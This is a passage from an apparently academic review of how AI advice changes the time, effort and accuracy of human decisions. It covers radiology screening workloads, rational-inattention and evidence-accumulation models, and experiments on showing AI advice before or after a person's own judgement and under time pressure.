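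On average, radiologists spent 39 seconds on mammograms that the software tagged normal and 67 seconds on the rest. These times can't show how much time AI saved, because the researchers could time only the readings done with the software. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) cite these figures as a 43% fall in reading time, but the figures compare easy images with harder ones. In the Korean study, radiologists read the images that the software classified as normal 5.3 seconds faster than the others even when they couldn't see its results. Showing them the results widened the gap to 7.8 seconds, so about two-thirds of that gap was there without help from AI.

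In Germany, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about disagreements with the AI among 260,739 women, and the second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses. If each alert added about 70 seconds, the difference between the median reading times of 99 and 30 seconds, the alerts took about 43 hours, or 13 minutes per cancer. This estimate is rough because medians understate the effect of very long readings, and the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

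### Time that moves to other people

An AI tool can save one person's time by creating work for someone else. In many European breast screening programmes, if the two radiologists who read a mammogram disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where another radiologist or a group decides.

In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) simulated replacing the second radiologist with AI on 275,900 past mammograms from Britain and Hungary. Screening was about as accurate as with two radiologists, but the share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

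One reason is that the AI raised more false alarms. At the British sites, it flagged about one in ten healthy women, while the first radiologist flagged one in twenty or fewer. Another possible reason is that the original second radiologists could see the first radiologist's opinion before giving their own, which would have made disagreement less likely.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that AI would still have cut the radiologists' total work by 30.0% to 44.8%. The range depends on how long arbitration takes. Counting one ordinary reading as one unit of work, and assuming that arbitration takes four times as long, the work per mammogram is:

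- Two radiologists: 2 + 0.033 × 4 = 2.132
- One radiologist and AI: 1 + 0.123 × 4 = 1.492

The saving is 0.640 out of 2.132, or 30.0%. If arbitration takes only as long as an ordinary reading, its weight is 1 instead of 4, and the work falls from 2.033 to 1.123, a saving of 44.8%.

The result depends on how many people take part in arbitration. In Germany, at least three radiologists attend the meeting that settles a suspicious case. If three people each spent four times as long as on an ordinary reading, arbitration would take 12 units, and replacing a radiologist would increase the work per mammogram from 2.396 to 2.476 units. Replacing a radiologist saves one unit per mammogram but sends an extra 9% of mammograms to arbitration, so it saves work only if arbitration takes less than about 11 units.

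The factor of four is an assumption, as nobody timed any arbitration for this estimate. The simulation reused decisions that radiologists had made years earlier, without seeing the AI's results. They might have decided faster or argued longer if they had seen the AI's marks.

Sossavi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of AI in breast screening and found changes in arbitration ranging from a 29% fall to a 305% rise. The largest increases came from simulations in which AI replaced the second radiologist. However, when researchers in Sweden tried this in a working screening programme, the number of cases needing discussion fell by 21%. The change in arbitration also depends heavily on the AI's threshold for flagging a mammogram. In the Australian simulation with the 305% rise, a stricter threshold cut the increase to 113%.

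Programmes can avoid much of this extra work by using AI, as the MASAI trial did, to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. In the studies that used AI this way and reported arbitration, the amount of arbitration stayed about the same or fell, and the number of first and second readings dropped by 44% to 70%.

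## Why people think longer, or less, when given AI advice

How much time AI advice adds or saves depends partly on the tool and partly on how much people choose to think after receiving it. Some people agree at once and skip work they would have done alone. Others think longer because the advice makes them doubt the answer they were about to give. Psychologists and economists have modeled this choice, and their models help explain why the same tool can speed up one decision and slow down the next.

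### Effort against accuracy

A person comparing several options could weigh every fact about each of them, look only at the most important fact, or do something in between. In the effort–accuracy framework, which Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) describe in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, people choose a method by weighing its chance of picking the best option against the effort of carrying it out, so doing less than a full analysis can be sensible.

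Payne and colleagues measure the effort a decision method takes by counting its small mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. Suppose a doctor is choosing among three treatments. Each treatment is rated on four qualities, such as safety, and each quality has a weight for how much it matters. The most thorough method is to multiply every rating by its weight, add up the results for each treatment and pick the highest total. If the doctor rereads the weights each time, this takes 24 readings, 12 multiplications, 9 additions and 2 comparisons, or 47 steps. A shortcut is to find the quality with the largest weight and pick the treatment rated highest on it. This takes 7 readings and 5 comparisons, or 12 steps.

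The researchers simulated ten such methods on a computer. Some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as the full calculation and took far less effort, but none did well on every kind of problem. Payne and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by two of them, *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, in which some shortcuts did little better than chance once the clearly inferior options were removed.

When time was short, several shortcuts were more accurate than the full calculation. If the doctor has time for only 30 steps, the full method gives totals for only two of the three treatments, while the shortcut takes fewer than 30 steps. In two experiments that tracked which information people looked at, participants under time pressure changed their methods in roughly the ways that improved accuracy in the simulation.

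People don't always adapt well, though. *When time is money* reports two experiments on choices in which delay was costly. People told to put accuracy first had a lower expected payoff than people told to save effort.

An AI recommendation lets people decide in almost no steps, by reading it and agreeing. A tool can also make more careful methods easier, for example by doing a doctor's multiplications. People could use the effort they save for a fuller analysis or simply put in less effort overall.

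*An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids* (Todd and Benbasat, 1991) reports three experiments in which participants chose among options with software that gave different amounts of help with processing information, remembering it and keeping track of it. Participants tended to adapt their method to the help available in ways that reduced their effort. Todd and Benbasat concluded that researchers shouldn't assume people use decision aids only to make better decisions.

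This suggests that a tool improves decisions most reliably when the easiest way to use it is also accurate. However, the experiments were about personal preferences, where a poor choice matters less than a wrong diagnosis. People may be less willing to trade accuracy for ease when more is at stake.

### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see overreliance on AI advice largely as a choice. A person can rely on the advice, or can engage with the task by checking the advice or working alone. On their account, people overrely when checking takes too much effort for what it gains. Many researchers have instead blamed overreliance on built-in biases in human thinking.

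In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile if

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check catches the error × value of a right answer > cost of the check

Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches nine errors in ten, and a right answer earns $1. Checking then earns a person 18 cents more on average, so it is worthwhile for anyone who would make the effort for less than that. If a better AI is wrong only 2% of the time, checking adds less than 2 cents. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate AI, and a larger share of its mistakes may get through.

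Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and this path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

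The first study used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers on the medium mazes than on the small ones. The drawn path made no clear difference on the small or medium mazes, but on the large ones it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Solving a large maze alone is hard, while checking whether a line crosses a wall is fairly easy. The researchers had also expected a benefit on the medium mazes, so the saving in effort may have to be large before people change what they do.

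The next two studies varied how hard the explanation was to use. One version described the path in words, such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace for themselves. Explanations that took less effort to follow reduced overreliance more. In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on easy explanations than on difficult ones, and on explanations for hard mazes than for easy ones.

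These results may explain why earlier experiments often found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. In some of those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For a question about a passage, for example, reading the AI's argument can take as much effort as reading the passage.

Mazes are an especially favourable case because they are hard to solve but easy to check. Any path that goes through a wall is certainly wrong. A mark on an X-ray saves much less work, because it shows the reader where to look but the reader still has to judge whether the shadow is a fracture. Interfaces that force people to think before they can agree make agreeing harder, rather than making checking easier.

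### A price on attention

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, model this weighing of costs and benefits mathematically. They use rational inattention, an economic theory in which people have limited attention and use it where it is worth the effort.

Suppose someone has to say whether a bone is healthy or broken, and earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. They start out, say, 80% sure that the bone is healthy. They can study the X-ray as closely as they like, but they lose λ points for each unit of information they take in. λ is higher for someone who is rushed or doing several things at once.

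The model measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. For a belief p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.693, when p is 50%, and falls to zero when the person is certain. Moving from 50% to 73% sure reduces it to 0.582, so at λ = 1 this costs 0.111 points.

Boyacı and colleagues show that the person studies the image only if their belief lies between two limits:

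lower limit = 1 / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

upper limit = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

With λ = 1, the limits are 0.27 and 0.73. Someone who starts between them studies the image until they are 73% sure of one answer or the other, so they are right 73% of the time. Someone who starts outside the limits answers immediately, because the gain in accuracy from studying the image wouldn't be worth the time. For example, a reader who starts out 80% sure of "healthy" gives that answer immediately and is right 80% of the time. Readers who study the image are less accurate only because they started out less certain.

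Now suppose the reader gets advice from an AI. In 71% of cases, the advice makes them 90% sure that the bone is healthy, and they say so at once. In the other 29%, it makes them only 55% sure. That is between the limits, so they study the image and are right 73% of the time. Their overall accuracy is

0.71 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 0.73 ≈ 0.85

Average effort rises from zero to about 0.03 points. The five-point gain in accuracy comes entirely from the extra study. Without it, the reader would have said "healthy" in every case, since that answer is more likely to be right even at 55%, and would still have been right 80% of the time. The advice is useful because it picks out the cases worth studying longer.

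The advice also changes the mix of errors. In 100 cases, the reader alone misses 20 fractures and raises no false alarms. With the advice, the reader misses about 12 fractures and raises about 3 false alarms. Advice this strong could come from an AI that flags 64% of broken bones and 20% of healthy ones. Such an AI would be right in only 77% of cases and the reader alone is right in 80%, but together they are right in 85%, which is an example of synergy.

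In the main version of the model, the AI makes no mistakes but has only part of the information. A condition is present only if both of its signs are present, and the AI checks one of them. If that sign is missing, the condition is ruled out and the person has nothing left to think about. If it is there, the condition becomes more likely, and the person has to judge the other sign. The AI in the X-ray example never makes the reader certain, so it belongs to an extension of the model that covers machines that make mistakes. Boyacı and colleagues show that effort can rise from zero there too, when advice weakens a belief that was strong enough to act on without further thought.

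In the main version, the AI can either raise or lower effort, depending on how hard it is to pay attention. Suppose a quarter of all bones are broken. The AI rules out a break in half the images with certainty, and the rest are equally likely to show a broken or a healthy bone. Each cell in the last two columns of the table shows the result without the AI, then with it.

| Cost of attention (λ) | Beliefs worth studying | Accuracy | Effort |
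|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% to 88% | 88% → 94% | 0.099 → 0.082 |
| 1 | 27% to 73% | 75% → 87% | 0 → 0.055 |
| 2 | 38% to 62% | 75% → 81% | 0 → 0.030 |

At λ = 0.5, the reader would study every image without AI. With AI, the reader studies half of them, but effort falls by only about a sixth because those are the uncertain images, which need more study. At λ = 1, the reader would call every bone healthy without looking if there were no AI. With AI, half the images are uncertain enough to study, so effort rises.

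In this example, the AI increases effort whenever λ is above about 0.59. This is why Boyacı and colleagues link extra effort to time pressure and multitasking. Advice can replace some of the thinking that people with plenty of time were already doing, but people in a hurry had been skipping that thinking, so there is little for advice to replace. The increase in effort doesn't keep growing with λ, though. It is smaller at λ = 2 than at λ = 1, because someone under great pressure won't study any image for long.

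The reward for a right answer also affects whether the reader looks closely. So far, the example has given equal rewards for recognising broken and healthy bones. If recognising a broken bone is worth three times as much and λ is 1, the reader studies the image whenever they are between 36% and 97% sure the bone is healthy. A reader who is 80% sure would now look closely even without AI. This fits the maze study, in which people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when right answers paid more.

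A weakness of the model is its assumption that people combine advice with their own beliefs correctly, which implies that advice never lowers accuracy on average. But the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did worse with AI probabilities in some cases, apparently because they counted the same evidence twice. The model is better at explaining when advice makes people pay attention than at predicting whether their final answers improve.

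### Caution and better evidence

The attention model measures effort in units of information and doesn't predict how long a decision takes. Evidence accumulation models do, and they separate two reasons someone might take longer: requiring more evidence before deciding, and getting evidence more slowly.

In a common version, the diffusion decision model, a person keeps a running balance of the evidence for two answers. The balance starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer. It drifts towards the correct boundary on average but also moves about at random, and the person gives whichever answer it reaches first. The drift, v, measures how good the evidence is. The distance between the boundaries, a, measures caution. With the size of the random movements set to 1,

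accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−va)) / (1 + e^(−va))

The time is in arbitrary units and leaves out the moments spent first taking in the image and pressing the key.

| Drift (v) | Boundary separation (a) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 1.36 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 82% | 0.21 |

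The first four rows show one person's speed–accuracy curve. Raising the separation from 1 to 2 adds 15 points of accuracy and more than triples the time. Raising it to 3 adds slightly more time than the previous increase did, but only 7 points of accuracy.

In the last row, the evidence is better than in the first and the person is no more cautious. Accuracy rises by 9 points, to 82%, and decisions become slightly faster. In these models, someone with the weaker evidence could reach the same accuracy by being more cautious, but would take more than twice as long.

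The accuracy formula has the same form as the upper limit in the attention model, with va in place of 1/λ. Halving λ, the effort that attention takes, therefore has the same effect on accuracy as doubling the separation between the boundaries. A person who finds thinking effortful behaves like one who is satisfied with less evidence.

A tool can improve the evidence and make people more cautious at the same time. With v = 1.5 and a = 2, accuracy is 95% and the time is 0.60. Reaching the same accuracy with the original evidence takes 1.36.

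Advice can also give one answer a head start. Suppose the balance starts three-quarters of the way towards the answer the AI recommends, with v = 1 and a = 1, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accuracy rises from 73% to 81%, and the average time falls from 0.23 to 0.16. The head start saves time whether the advice is right or wrong, but the person accepts wrong advice 54% of the time, whereas on their own they would have given the same wrong answer 27% of the time.

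### Measuring caution with X-rays

Researchers can separate these effects by fitting a model to each person's answers and response times. Van Maanen and colleagues did this with their agree-or-disagree X-ray task, in which the advice was labeled as coming from either an AI or people (other participants in the first experiment, trained radiologists in the second). Each experiment had 46 participants, members of the public who worked online and judged 196 images under each label.

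Participants took 90 milliseconds longer with the AI label in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds longer in the second. In the first experiment, a coding error made the AI's advice right on 64% of images instead of 67%. This can't explain much of the delay. Participants answered 125 milliseconds faster when the advice was right, so a three-point difference in accuracy would add only about 4 milliseconds.

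The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for "agree" and "disagree" builds up separately, and the response is whichever reaches its threshold first. In the first experiment, evidence built up at the same rate whether the advice was labelled as a person's or an AI's, but the thresholds were higher for the AI. When the advice was right, the estimated distance to the "agree" threshold was 3.51 units for people's advice and 3.90 for the AI's. Evidence for agreeing grew by about 4 units per second, so the extra distance would take roughly a tenth of a second, close to the measured delay. The second experiment had similar results, although the difference in thresholds was less certain.

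Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that people were more cautious with advice from an AI. They suggest that participants may have been less sure how accurate the AI was, but the experiments didn't test this.

The extra caution did not visibly improve accuracy. In the first experiment, participants accepted correct advice 82% of the time and wrong advice 26% of the time, with no reliable difference between the labels. In the second, they accepted correct advice about healthy bones slightly less often when it came from the AI (88% compared with 92%). A higher threshold should make people a little more accurate, but the gain from such a short delay might be too small to measure.

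Participants also needed less evidence to agree with the advice than to disagree, regardless of the label. This bias was 5 to 30 times larger than the effect of the AI label. Some bias makes sense because the advice was right more often than not, but it could also lead to overreliance, like the head start in the diffusion model.

People in these experiments took longer over advice labelled AI than over advice labelled human. No one judged the X-rays without advice, so the results don't show whether either kind made people slower than they would have been alone.

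### How advice changes the evidence

*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes research with an unaided baseline. Participants judged whether pairs of aircraft were on course to come too close to each other, sometimes alone and sometimes with an automated recommendation. In the model, evidence for each answer accumulates separately. Advice can speed up accumulation for the recommended answer (excitation) and slow it down for the other answer (inhibition).

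The difference affects both time and accuracy. In an invented example, each answer needs 4 units of evidence. Without advice, evidence grows by 4 units per second for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, so they would finish in 1 second and 2 seconds. Excitation adds 1 unit per second and inhibition removes 1. The table gives the average finishing time of the correct answer, then of the wrong one.

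| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1.0 s, 2.0 s | 1.0 s, 2.0 s |
| Inhibition | 1.0 s, 4.0 s | 1.3 s, 2.0 s |
| Excitation | 0.8 s, 2.0 s | 1.0 s, 1.3 s |

The rates vary from case to case, so the wrong answer sometimes finishes first. With inhibition, good advice makes this happen much less often but doesn't speed up the correct answer. Wrong advice delays the correct answer, because the person has to overcome it. With excitation, good advice saves time, but wrong advice makes the wrong answer almost as fast as the correct one.

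Strickland and colleagues report that people mostly use inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is more reliable. In the example, people who doubt an aid would therefore avoid some errors but save little time. Once they trusted the aid enough to treat its advice as evidence in its own right, they would begin to save time, but its mistakes would also be more dangerous.

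The same framework shows how more effort can take less time. Strickland and colleagues define "urgency" as the total rate at which evidence builds up for all the answers, which can depend on arousal or overall effort. They define "quality" as the difference between the rates for the correct and wrong answers, which depends partly on how well the person focuses. Someone who concentrates harder may collect better evidence and finish sooner. But in the attention model, extra effort means processing more information, which would normally take longer.

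### From seconds to minutes

The experiments with evidence accumulation models studied very short decisions. Van Maanen and colleagues' participants judged 392 X-rays in about 26 minutes, including instructions, or less than four seconds each. The mazes took longer, but people still spent less than a minute on each of the largest ones, solving about 22 in a session planned to last 20 minutes. By contrast, doctors in the GPT-4 management trial averaged more than 11 minutes per case even without the chatbot.

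The general pattern probably holds at other timescales, because people's attention is always limited and it makes sense to spend more of it when advice raises a doubt than when it removes one. Radiologists in the South Korean hospital, who took about 15 seconds per chest X-ray, saved time when the software found nothing but not when it marked a possible abnormality, as one would expect from the attention model.

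The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. A 90-millisecond delay would be trivial in a ten-minute case, and scaling it up to the length of the case would be a guess. The cause might not carry over either, because people who pause briefly at the word "AI" may behave differently after reading several paragraphs from a chatbot, when they can judge its reasoning.

Longer decisions also violate some of the models' assumptions. The simple diffusion model assumes that evidence arrives at a steady average rate from a single source. But a doctor managing a patient asks for tests, waits for results and may realise halfway through that the problem is a different one. If a chatbot suggests an extra test, it changes both the evidence available and how the doctor weighs it. The diffusion model also doesn't naturally account for time spent typing a question or reading a reply, because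 that time isn't spent weighing evidence.

Payne and colleagues' step-counting approach suits long decisions better because it counts reading and comparing as steps. It can also describe someone who starts with a careful method and switches to a shortcut when time runs low. But it needs a list of the methods people might use, which is easier to write for a table of ratings than for a medical case with no fixed set of options.

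Fitting an evidence accumulation model to long cases would also take a great deal of data. The X-ray experiments recorded hundreds of response times per person, while the management trial collected at most five cases from each doctor. At the 13.5 minutes that doctors with GPT-4 took per case, one doctor would need about 88 hours to complete 392 cases. For decisions this long, researchers have to look for caution in other ways, such as changing the stakes or the time available and seeing how people respond.

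## When the advice is shown, and how much time people have

Designers can influence how much people think about a case by changing when the advice appears and how long people have to answer. Both choices also affect how long decisions take and which mistakes people make.

### Advice first or answer first

Showing a radiologist the AI's marks before they read the scan can save time, since checking a mark is quicker than searching the whole scan. But the marks also influence where the radiologist looks and what they expect to find. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first information one gets and adjust too little afterwards. Showing AI advice first therefore tends to make people rely on it too much.

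With AI-after, wrong advice can't affect the first answer, but reviewing the AI's marks afterward adds time unless people rush the first answer because they know help is coming. The typical mistake is underreliance, because people who have committed to an answer rarely change it.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that radiologists rarely changed a diagnosis they had already recorded when they then saw the AI's estimates. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's estimates with the X-ray, and eight saw them after recording a first diagnosis. Those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Their final answers were 90% accurate and the AI's were 94%, which implies that the AI was right about twice as often as they were when they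 still disagreed with it.

The AI-before group agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the AI-before group was 96% accurate when the AI was right, and the AI-after group was 94% accurate. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%.

The researchers expected AI-after to be much slower, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. They suggest the AI-before group may have considered the advice more carefully. The study was also too small to rule out a real difference. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute and the slowest over six, so the margin of error on the difference between the groups is more than a minute either way.

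Studies of lung scans do show a difference in reading time. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 studies of radiologists examining lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. In the studies that reported times, concurrent reading (AI-before) was 11% to 30% faster than reading alone, and second reading (AI-after) was 11% to 26% slower. Two of the studies, by Hsu and colleagues (2021) in Taiwan and Hu and colleagues (2022) in China, tested both orders.

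| | Hsu: seconds per scan | Hsu: nodules found | Hu: seconds per scan | Hu: nodules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 156 | 64% | 235 | 44% |
| Concurrent reading | 124 | 80% | 165 | 65% |
| Second reading | 197 | 82% | 294 | 67% |

Second reading found about 2 percentage points more nodules than concurrent reading, but it took 73 seconds longer per scan in Taiwan and 129 in China. Ewals and colleagues think concurrent reading is more practical because radiologists have full schedules. They also rated all 17 studies as having a high risk of bias in some respect. In many, the experts who decided which nodules were real knew what the AI had found. This probably exaggerates the benefit of AI in both orders, but it should affect the comparison between them less.

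Differences between the tasks may explain why the order in which advice was shown affected how long people took on lung scans but not on the dogs' X-rays. Marks on a lung scan can shorten the search, while the veterinary radiologists had to consider the same 33 findings regardless of when they saw the advice.

### Designs that force people to think

AI-after is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think when they make a decision. Doctors use checklists for the same purpose.

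Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, in another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Some participants also answered without AI.

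The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance from 64% to 48% but didn't make people more accurate overall. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and the figures imply that people got about 72% of those right with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. People using the forcing designs rejected more bad advice, but apparently more good advice too. They still did far worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who never saw its suggestions.

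The researchers didn't report completion times, so the time spent per avoided mistake is unknown. The 30-second wait was long for this task, since the whole session, including 26 questions and the questionnaires, averaged 15 minutes.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked least the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. But when asked whether they would like to use the system often, they rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary designs 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The conclusion rests mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. That could happen with any design, because people who trust a system more accept more of its mistakes.

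Forcing helped people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Yet those who enjoyed demanding thinking were the ones who clearly preferred the ordinary designs.

Chatbot answers give people much more to check than one-line suggestions do. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who imagined a failed step, but neither group clearly differed from those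 who did no exercise. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without an exercise. The experiment gives little reason to expect a benefit from either question. Participants rated the failed-step question as more helpful, although people who answered it missed more errors than the assumptions group before the adjustment.

### Advice under time pressure

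Swaroop and colleagues ran two online experiments in which participants acted as doctors for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. For example, brain fog might indicate low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with thirst, bloating and a migraine might mean that the alien needed tranquilizers. Participants had to work through the rules and choose one medicine.

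The best medicine earned 1 point, a suitable but less good one earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less good one 20% and a wrong one 20%, which gave it an average accuracy of 0.70. It also gave an intermediate symptom as its reason, which people could easily check. The researchers measured overreliance as how often people gave the AI's answer when it wasn't the best medicine.

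Participants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with AI-before, with AI-after, or with a mixture in which each question came with one of these three at random. Two on-screen timers were meant to create time pressure. One counted down the time left in the session. The other allowed 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, but people could still answer after that. With AI-after, people had another 20 seconds to reconsider.

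In Experiment 1, 159 people each worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in every other shift.

| | Accuracy, no timers | Seconds, no timers | Overreliance, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds, timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 63 | – | 59% | 41 | – |
| AI-before | 74% | 48 | 51% | 72% | 39 | 56% |
| AI-after | 75% | 65 | 37% | 75% | 56 | 42% |
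| Mixed | 70% | 61 | 59% | 65% | 44 | 65% |

Among the three groups with AI, these differences were statistically significant:

- AI-before was faster than AI-after, with and without timers.
- The mixed group overrelied more than the AI-after group, with and without timers.
- With timers, the mixed group was less accurate than both the AI-before and AI-after groups, and faster than the AI-after group.

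Without timers, accuracy didn't clearly differ among the three groups. The researchers had predicted that timers would increase overreliance in the AI-before condition, but the rise from 51% to 56% could be due to chance.

A design flaw makes the columns without timers hard to interpret. People who had worked a shift with timers kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared, so many of the "no timers" answers came from people who had already learned to hurry.

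Experiment 2 avoided this problem. Its 316 participants each worked a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or without any.

| | Accuracy, no timers | Seconds, no timers | Overreliance, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds, timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| AI-before | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| AI-after | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
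| Mixed | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the three AI groups didn't clearly differ in accuracy, time or overreliance. With timers, the AI-before group was 14 seconds faster than the AI-after group and about as accurate. Its overreliance was 59%, significantly higher than the 41% without timers and the AI-after group's 44% with timers.

Under time pressure, AI-before gave the better balance of speed and accuracy on this task. That result depends partly on how the researchers scored it. Accepting a less good medicine counted as overreliance but still earned half a point, so people lost little by wrongly copying the AI. In an emergency room, an 18-point rise in overreliance could do much more harm than one would expect from a three-point fall in the average score.

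AI-before was also faster without time pressure. People in the mixed group got both kinds of help, and without timers they took 60 seconds with AI-before and 95 with AI-after.

In this experiment, advice helped most when people were in a hurry. The timers lowered accuracy from 66% to 51% for people working without AI, while none of the AI groups lost more than three points.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied pressure only with AI-after. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw the AI's opinion, and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. In one round, people earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds, compared with 30 without the limit, and were slightly less accurate. When the AI gave a written explanation,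 they also followed less of its good advice and rejected less of its bad advice. They had about 10 seconds to spare, so part of the harm probably came from feeling rushed.

In another round, people lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but were hardly any more accurate. People can identify fake reviews only about 55% of the time, so spending longer on this task probably improves accuracy very little.

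Which step is rushed may also matter. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues on AI-after, in which giving people less time for their first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, perhaps because keeping an answer is quicker than weighing a new one.

Delaying the advice might give people time to form their own view even when they have only seconds to decide. In Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, 17 people watched a virtual landscape from a drone and had about two and a half seconds to decide whether each object was a target. When the AI's cue was wrong, they were right 50.2% of the time with an instant cue and 61.1% with a delayed one. But the AI that gave delayed cues was also more accurate overall, so the experiment can't separate the effect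 of the delay from the effect of the AI's accuracy.

### Different help for different people

In both of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people who overrelied a lot in the first half tended to do so in the second half too. The researchers split participants in Experiment 2 evenly into "overreliers" and "not-overreliers". They then compared what helped each among people in the mixed group who had timers, since these people had used every kind of help.

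On hard puzzles, overreliers (the half of participants more likely to accept bad advice) scored 55% when they saw the AI's advice first and 70% when they answered before seeing it, though answering first took them longer. On easy puzzles, seeing the advice first was faster for them and about as accurate. The other half did about as well on hard puzzles either way, and finished sooner when they saw the advice first. This suggests that a tool could ask people to answer first only when the case is hard and the person tends to accept bad advice.

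The researchers looked for patterns in data they had already collected and didn't test a prediction. The mixed group with timers had only about 45 people before the researchers split it, and nobody used a tool that adapted. The not-overreliers did better than both the AI and people working alone, but that is partly true by definition, because someone who accepts few bad recommendations will usually score well. The pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

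None of the personality measures the researchers collected reliably predicted overreliance, so a tool would have to identify overreliers from their behaviour. The researchers report that overreliers were also faster, but the correlations they give, −0.04 and −0.02, are practically zero.

Other researchers have adapted help to the case instead of the person. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Noti and Chen and by Ma and colleagues, who made people more accurate by showing a recommendation only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calls this approach promising. But people may treat advice differently when they see it less often. In Experiment 2, people without timers overrelied on AI-before more when it appeared on only some questions. This effect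 disappeared with timers, perhaps because people were already overrelying so much.

Chatbots blur the distinction between AI-before and AI-after because people can ask for advice at any point, object to it and ask again. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which studies personalised advice from chatbots, cites evidence that these exchanges can help people judge when to rely on the AI but can also lead them to accept its mistakes.

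### Combining judgements without giving advice

Another option is to use the AI's answer without showing it to the person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call their version a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy of this rule is

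accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

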